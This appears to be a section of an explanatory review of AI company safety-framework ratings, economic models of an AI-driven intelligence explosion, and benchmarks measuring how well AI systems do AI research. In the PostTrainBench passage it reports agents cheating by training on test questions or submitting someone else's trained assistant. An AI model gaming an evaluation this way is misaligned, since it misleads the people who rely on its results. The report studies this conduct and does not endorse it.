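SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates only the commitments in companies' published safety frameworks, and gives a percentage instead of a letter. Its criteria cover how a company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, reduces them, and assigns responsibility for decisions. The last of these includes whether the process has independent oversight.

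In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. SaferAI considered even the highest score "weak". Its founder, Siméon Campos, said Google scored low because it had made few firm commitments, despite doing some good safety research. The AI Safety Index gives credit for that research in a separate domain, and its reviewers also placed Google DeepMind above Meta on safety frameworks. Both companies revised their frameworks between the two assessments, so both rankings could have been right when they were made.

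The frameworks fall short under both methods, but the methods are not independent. The institute takes the indicators for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although its own reviewers decide the grades. If SaferAI's criteria omit an important safeguard, the index will probably omit it too.

### Grades and the probability of harm

Neither method estimates how likely a company is to cause a disaster. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. The grades also do not adjust for how powerful a company's models are. Anthropic has the best overall grade, yet the index's appendix describes it as arguably "the leading driver of the superintelligence race", partly because of its emphasis on recursive self-improvement. A company with weaker models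 and no published plan could earn an F while being much less likely to start an intelligence explosion.

The evidence comes mostly from what the companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify their claims and assumes that official reports are truthful. It acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. This is a particular problem with Chinese companies, which may respond to official standards and draft rules instead of publishing voluntary frameworks. The institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce bias against these companies, but reviewers still cannot see what a company does in private.

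Grading companies on disclosure can also penalise those that answer candidly. OpenAI admitted that its external tests had finished late, and the institute now recommends that it assess such risks before broad internal use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not disclose their timing and received no such recommendation. Companies might answer less openly next time unless reviewers treat a missing answer at least as severely as a bad one.

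The publisher campaigns for limits on recursive self-improvement, and it also chooses the indicators, selects the reviewers and writes the summary. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. Another tracks how a company engages with proposed safety laws. A company that sincerely considers such measures misguided can therefore lose marks for its political views. After the Winter edition, Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed the poor results on a lack of regulation that let competition override safety precautions, but the grades alone cannot establish that cause.

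The institute leaves the grading to outside experts and publishes the evidence they saw, including the survey replies. Readers who distrust the grades can still use OpenAI's answer about the timing of its tests, or the absence of research-automation results from xAI. The evidence stops at 3 June, before most of the acceleration that Amodei dates to about the summer.

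## Models of the feedback loop

Experts disagree mainly about how much automation would speed up AI progress, which depends on two opposing effects. Better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which speeds up progress, but each advance uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows it. Economists have a standard model for weighing these effects, and several groups have fitted it to data on AI. Their results lean towards acceleration, but the data are poor and the model omits obstacles that could reverse the conclusion.

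### The standard model

The model adapts a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by efficiency. If this year's algorithms need a third of the compute that last year's needed to reach the same performance, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. E is the amount of research labour, human or automated.

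The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β were 0, a team of constant size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. The larger β is, the faster that percentage shrinks as A rises.

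While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation removes that limit. On a fixed stock of chips, software that runs twice as efficiently can support twice as many automated researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Writing this as E = kA, where k is a constant, and substituting it into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the rate falls, and if the two are equal, it stays constant. Researchers usually state the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is what they call the returns to research effort.

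The step from A to E is exact only when A measures how efficiently AI systems run, but most of the data measure how efficiently they are trained. Better training makes a company's automated researchers more capable without increasing their number, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the workforce, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

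### What the exponents imply

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software alone improves training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

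Small changes in the exponents change the result a lot. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings take about 75 months.

| Months needed for | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (r ≈ 1.4) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd doubling | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 5th doubling | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
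| 9th doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine | about 17 | about 41 | about 75 |

AI systems do all the research in every column, and only the exponents differ. In the accelerating column, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 19 months. The model must break down before that point, but it is unclear how far the acceleration would go before something stopped it.

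### Eth and Davidson's case for an explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who also contributed to Chan and colleagues' paper, argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that an explosion is plausible. They expect progress to jump in speed and then accelerate, with the jump coming because a company that had automated its research could soon run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then accelerate if software quality grew faster than the research effort needed to improve it.

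Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how long software efficiency takes to double. In the 2010s, it doubled every 15 or 16 months for image recognition and every four to six months for machine translation. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months, while the cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months. Part of the fall in cost came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so they settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running. They then used the number of human researchers in the field to estimate research effort, and concluded that software efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort. In the standard model, this would mean r is above 1.

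This argument has the advantage of not requiring a sudden breakthrough. Ordinary software improvements, at rates already seen, would be enough once they fed back into the workforce. But the conclusion depends on the two growth rates, which are both hard to measure.

### Estimates of r

Later in 2025, Ho and Whitfill tested how reliable such estimates are. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they compared software progress with research effort in two ways.

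One method used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error. The central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% range was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. In the other two fields, the ranges were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so their data are compatible with either an explosion or a fizzle.

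The other method used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training roughly tripled each year. If software improves at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and Whitfill give compute two-thirds of the weight in research effort, in line with its share of spending. With these figures, r is about 0.96, very close to the threshold.

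These estimates could be too low. Language models rely on ideas from other fields, such as a wiring method inspired by computer vision research, and OpenAI draws on academic research. University staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so counting them would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r. Most estimates also leave out improvements after a model's initial training. And making AI systems smarter may speed up research more than adding more of them, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

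They could also be too high, because software and compute grew together. Some software advances, such as the Transformer, bring large gains only when compute is plentiful, so they would help less if companies had to work with a fixed stock of chips. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected more compute. With a fixed supply, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

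The 17-month figure is less reliable than the claim that r exceeds 1. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill regard as unrealistic. They hope that r, the ratio of the two exponents, is more reliable than either exponent, but the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between them. If both were half as large, r would stay the same, each doubling would take about 87% as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

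### Scarce compute for experiments

The calculations so far assume that the number of automated researchers can grow without more chips for their experiments. These researchers might design experiments well enough to need fewer experiments, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips, as some of the 25 interviewed researchers suggested. Economists describe this difference using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits progress, however much labour is available.

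Even in the intermediate case, σ = 1, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, including the optimistic ones, would fall below 1 if only labour grew. They calculate that r must then be cut to a third, because compute has about two-thirds of the weight in research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute can replace research labour (σ) from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. A larger shift in spending towards compute in response would imply that compute replaces labour more easily. They estimated σ = 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

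Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, counting experiments near the scale of frontier models instead of raw compute. As frontier models grow, a realistic test of a new method has to grow too, so cheaper chips may not buy more useful experiments. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. But if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

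More efficient algorithms don't remove this bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs by the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small models could remove it. Researchers already use small models to predict how much larger ones will perform, and automated researchers might learn to do this better. The predictions would have to keep improving, however, because a fixed reduction in the size of experiments raises the number of useful experiments only once.

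Neither estimate of σ deserves much confidence. The study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect holds constant the number of frontier-scale experiments, which their second analysis needs to measure. The assumption may also be wrong for OpenAI itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the company's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10%. The higher estimate of σ also drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently.

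Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a version of the model with σ at about 0.83. In this version, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold, so a year's progress would take 12 days. A real workforce would achieve less, and the burst would fade as ideas became harder to find. Even so, scarce compute could rule out endless acceleration and still allow years of progress within months.

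### Limited data

AI systems have learned mainly from text on the internet and examples written by experts. According to Chan and colleagues, if present trends continue, new internet data will arrive too slowly to sustain today's pace of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that know more than they do.

Companies have partly escaped this limit in mathematics and programming. A system attempts a problem, a computer checks the answer, and the system learns from the result. Much AI research suits this method because an agent can change some training code and soon see whether the model trains faster, whereas a system that studies biology may have to wait for laboratory results.

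Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI systems might become extraordinarily good at optimising code while improving slowly at work that offers no quick feedback. An advance in learning from few examples could spread the gains to broad capabilities, but the model gives no reason to expect one.

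How much data contributed to past progress is also uncertain. If most software gains came from better data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely. They would not dismiss it, since AI systems can also filter data, write new problems and help build training environments for other systems.

### Tasks that stay with people

The standard model assumes that AI systems do all the research. If people keep some of it, their part can limit the whole. Computer engineers describe this limit with Amdahl's law, which Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to science. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster and the rest stays the same, then

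overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days of the work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but people still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 10.9 days and runs about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not speed up the project more than tenfold as long as people do that remaining tenth of the work.

The ceiling from Amdahl's law may be too strict, since extra work on one task can sometimes make up for less work on another. Thousands of small trial runs, for example, might partly replace an expert's judgement about which to try. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general ceiling, 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where α is the automated share of tasks and σ measures how well one research task can make up for another. The formula applies when σ is between 0 and 1, and as σ approaches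 0, the ceiling becomes the one in Amdahl's law.

| Share of tasks automated | Greatest speed-up if tasks cannot replace one another (σ near 0) | Greatest speed-up if they partly can (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The ceilings rise steeply as the last unautomated tasks disappear, so the speed of automation matters as much as its present extent. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But they know of no data showing which research tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would slow the rest. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) treats the strength of bottlenecks as one of three key quantities, along with the share of tasks that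 AI performs and its productivity at them. Tests of AI systems measure this productivity much better than they measure bottlenecks.

### Long training runs

Some delays would remain even if AI systems did all the work and had plenty of chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the standard model treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in steps. A discovery cannot speed up the next round of research until a better system exists to do it. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time one cycle of the loop takes.

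If a generation always takes at least three months, there can be at most four a year. If each one doubled the quality of the software, the gain over a year would be 16-fold. If the gains themselves grew, from 2-fold to 4, 8 and 16, it would be 1,024-fold. Growth can therefore still be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time, as it does in the standard model when r exceeds 1. That would require generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough to fit infinitely many generations into that time.

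Ord considers this very unlikely. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the code that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system better, so those gains would soon run out. A better initial training run takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades. He suggests that growth rates might climb while AI systems shorten the cycle and then settle at a high but steady level. Progress would later slow as the software approached some limit.

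Developers can shorten the wait for better models by using more efficient training methods, which Forethought points out make training runs faster, or by repeatedly improving a finished model without training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Automated research would not be safe even if generation time were fixed. Ord observes that if AI systems made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would arrive every year without any change in the shape of the progress curve.

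### Limits on parallel work

The standard model also lets any number of researchers work at once. Taken literally, it implies that a large enough workforce could make unlimited progress in five minutes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next.

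For Trammell, the outcome depends on how quickly people or AI systems get better at dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. If these methods improve as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

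Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge, without years of education, and share code and results. Trammell accepts that this could bring a large one-off gain, but a million copies of one system may all make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Future AI teams could be more varied than human ones, since developers can alter a neural network much more freely than a brain. He still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, and mainly disputes forecasts of when it will happen.

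### Self-sustaining acceleration

Each of these obstacles weakens the link between better AI and faster research. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the current strength of the whole loop. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up, even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Fast progress alone does not prove that this state has been reached, because companies keep adding staff and chips.

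One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Its data suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those points would have to roughly double research effort, or raise research productivity by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make a research team about 15% more productive.

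The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it refers to Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. They conclude that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining but might become so soon, because the gain per point seems to be rising.

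Their threshold is no more certain than the estimate they compare with it. The threshold assumes that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. Changing only that figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%. Research effort has probably also grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation supports the view that the loop is strengthening, but it cannot reliably show whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

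Crossing the line would not guarantee a lasting explosion, because AI systems might accelerate one part of development only until it had no room left to improve. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a chip is already 50% efficient, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, since AI systems will be better at improving some parts of training than others.

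Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by analogy with epidemics. His reproduction number compares how much an improvement helps the next round of research with how much harder further progress has become. When the number is above 1, the effects of small improvements grow with each cycle. If each cycle multiplied the effect by 1.5 and took three months, the effect would double in about five months, however large the workforce. A company could cross the threshold before anyone noticed faster progress. Several companies building on one another's advances could cross it together even if none had done so alone.

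### An experiment on researchers and compute

Whitfill and Wu drew opposite conclusions from one set of records, so more historical data of the same quality would not settle the compute dispute. A controlled experiment could help more, and Cunningham and colleagues propose one in which companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. AI agents could supply the extra labour, which would make the trial cheaper.

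In a simple version of the experiment, every team would have the same amount of time to make a model train more efficiently. Some teams would have their usual resources, while others would get twice the labour, twice the compute or both. If doubling labour alone helped almost as much as doubling both, scarce compute would be a weak reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. If extra labour achieved little without extra compute, a shortage of chips would soon limit what a growing AI workforce could achieve.

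The company would then have to try the best improvements on much larger models. Whitfill and Wu found that how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other depends on whether useful experiments must grow as frontier models do, and only a large-scale test can show whether small experiments are enough. Ho and Whitfill note that such a test would take enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

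Trammell suggests putting many more agents on a well-defined task, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, to see when they begin to duplicate one another's work and whether better coordination delays that point. Keeping the time period fixed would help separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Such trials would still cover only today's systems and a limited range of team sizes. Ord warns that without strong assumptions, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion.

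If companies will not run the trials, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would be guesses, but they would come from people who regularly have to choose between more researchers and more compute.

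## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

Economic models of the feedback loop assume that AI systems can do research, and tests measure how much of it they can do so far. Scores have risen very fast on tasks that a computer can mark. These scores are a poorer guide to how much the systems speed up a real research team, and the tests barely cover choosing what to research.

### Measuring a time horizon

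The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, bases it on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can mark. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow attempts distort less than an ordinary average. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, P, to the human time, t. The curve has the form

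P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. If h were eight hours and b were 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of attempts at two-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at 32-hour tasks.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average, and the agent's chance on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

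The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the task. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time, so a one-week horizon represents less than a week of that person's work.

### The latest figures

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The new test suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6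 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal puts the doubling time for the length of tasks models can finish at roughly 3.6 months.

A year earlier, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Growth from five hours to 40 is three doublings, or one every four months, which roughly matches the reported rate even though METR changed the tasks in between. This growth also outpaced an informed forecast by Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026, she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and put only a 20% chance on more than about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

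These abilities are hard to measure partly because there are too few long tasks. The suite METR introduced in January, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. When a model completes nearly everything in the suite, there are too few failures to locate its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

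Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. To time two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, an evaluator would have to pay for 3,200 hours of work. Open-ended tasks are also harder to score, because a person has to judge the result and experts may disagree. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them would raise the horizons by 28%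 to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this has not been tested.

### Doubling times of three, four and seven months

Sources differ on whether time horizons double every three, four or seven months. All three figures come from METR's data and differ mainly because the trend lines start in different years. The table gives the doubling times METR published in January 2026 and the growth each implies. The last column extends each trend from a 40-hour work week to a four-week working month, which takes two doublings.

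| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from a work week to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months | 3.6-fold | 13 months |
| From 2023 | 131 days, or about four months | 6.9-fold | 9 months |
| From 2024 | 89 days, or about three months | 17-fold | 6 months |

Progress sped up over the period, so measuring from a later start gives a shorter doubling time. The three-month figure is the most up to date but is based on the fewest models. The 3.6-month figure reported in November falls between the two shorter doubling times.

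The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two trend lines used mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

Doubling the time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. An increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. The best models' time horizons rose from a few minutes with GPT-4 to about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025,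 so some of the rapid growth since 2024 may have come from the range where progress is easier. This cannot explain the later growth from five hours to a work week.

### Tests of research work

Other tests cover particular parts of AI research. METR introduced an early example, RE-Bench, in 2024, with seven open-ended problems in research engineering. Agents beat human experts when both had two hours but lost when both had eight, which suggested that people made better use of extra time. RE-Bench is now mainly of historical interest, though METR uses its problems in the time-horizon suite.

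CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce published research. The model receives a paper's code and data, reruns the analysis and checks whether the results match. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly 100% of the time fifteen months later. The benchmark compares models with the published results, not with human performance. Reproducing a study is useful practice for original work, but someone else has already chosen the question and designed the experiment.

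Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, set agents the larger task of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model, which can only continue text, into a useful assistant. Each agent received one of four small raw models and had ten hours on a single high-end chip, with internet access, to improve the model's score on one of seven tests. The agent had to find its own training data and choose its own method. Rank and colleagues compared the results with the official assistants that the models' developers had built from the same raw models, using expert teams and far more computing time.

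In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models and 51.1% for the official assistants. Progress was fast, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored only 9.9%. But the raw models reached 18.1% without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the agents' gain may therefore have come from teaching the models what kind of answer the tests required.

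In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. Its first training attempt used about 203,000 examples and ran out of time. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run, tracked down a missing file that had prevented the evaluation, and trained again on up to 30,000 examples. Gemma's accuracy rose from 0 to 37.3% in nine hours and 20 minutes, and the calls to Claude cost $4.62.

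Models trained by agents sometimes beat the official assistants on a single skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's version. Google had to build a model that was good at many things, while the agent could focus on that test alone.

A PostTrainBench score also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% with OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7% with an open-source alternative. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting an assistant someone else had already trained. Another AI model checked for cheating, and flagged runs received the raw model's score, so the results depend partly on how much cheating it caught. Several teams have since improved on the March results by giving agents a more structured way to search for data or plan their training,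 according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026).

Anthropic has repeated one test with every new model. The company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

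Claude is clearly better than people at this task within a working day, but the comparison doesn't show what a person could do in several weeks. Nor does it show that Anthropic can train its frontier models 52 times faster, because engineers have usually optimised production code already, which leaves much less to gain.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how much faster people work with a better model, not how much faster their programs run. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot, and it had no group working without AI, so it doesn't measure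 the total gain from using AI.

### Two studies of whole research projects

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which agents powered by Claude ran an AI safety research project from hypotheses to results. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may face the same difficulty if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the usual form of the experiment, the weaker model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and the stronger model learns from those labels. A good method gets the stronger model to perform better than its supervisor.

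The study measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weaker model's performance, and the ceiling is the stronger model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that recovered 23% of the gap would reach 64.6%, and one that recovered 97% would reach 79.4%.

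Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel and tried again. They recovered 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. If the two people worked 40-hour weeks, they spent about 80 hours in total, a tenth of the agents' time, so the study doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person. But 800 hours is 20 working weeks for one person, and the agents' compute cost about $22 an hour, so a company could afford to run many such projects at once.

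The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One possible reason is that agents with a clear score to improve and hundreds of hours can find methods that work only on the particular small models and data in the experiment. Such methods are of little use for supervising a frontier model. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

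The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its university collaborators, generates research ideas, writes and runs the experiments, and writes up the results as a paper. *Nature* published the work in March 2026. Chan and colleagues call this kind of pipeline an early proof of concept because one of the system's papers passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

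People contributed to this success by giving the system a broad topic that suited the workshop and picking three of its papers to submit. Reviewers scored one highly enough to accept it, and the team then withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand. Workshops are generally easier to get into than the main conference. Reviewers also judge mostly from the text and seldom rerun the experiments, so a competent paper about an unimportant idea can pass.

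Anthropic's agents had a precise measure of success but did not choose their problem. The AI Scientist chose its own ideas within a topic, but the evidence of their quality is the opinion of a few reviewers. No AI system in either study picked a question whose answer changed how companies build frontier models.

### Test scores and usable work

High scores on programming tests have not always led to faster work. In early 2025, when models already did well on such tests, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, yet they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

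The slowdown no longer applies to current systems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), follow-up data suggest that newer models speed developers up materially. METR cannot say by how much, because the trial method no longer works well. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld some tasks, because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk working without it. The remaining tasks were the ones where AI helped least, so the raw data probably understate the gain. Many developers also run several agents at once, and when tasks overlap, the time taken for each one no longer measures productivity.

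Code that passes automated tests may still not be good enough to use. SWE-bench gives an AI system a real bug report and the code of an open-source project, then grades the fix by running the project's automated tests. In March 2026, METR reported that the people who maintain such projects would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed. They objected to poor code quality and breaches of project conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

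This matters for time horizons because they rely on automatic marking too. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it passes half of its attempts. If people would accept only half of the solutions that pass, the agent would produce usable work in a quarter of its attempts at tasks of that length. The rejection rate for one set of bug repairs may not apply to other tasks, and Anthropic says that the quality of Claude's code has improved since late 2025. An agent can also often fix code that a maintainer sends back with comments, but the test score doesn't count the time someone spends reading the code and writing the comments.

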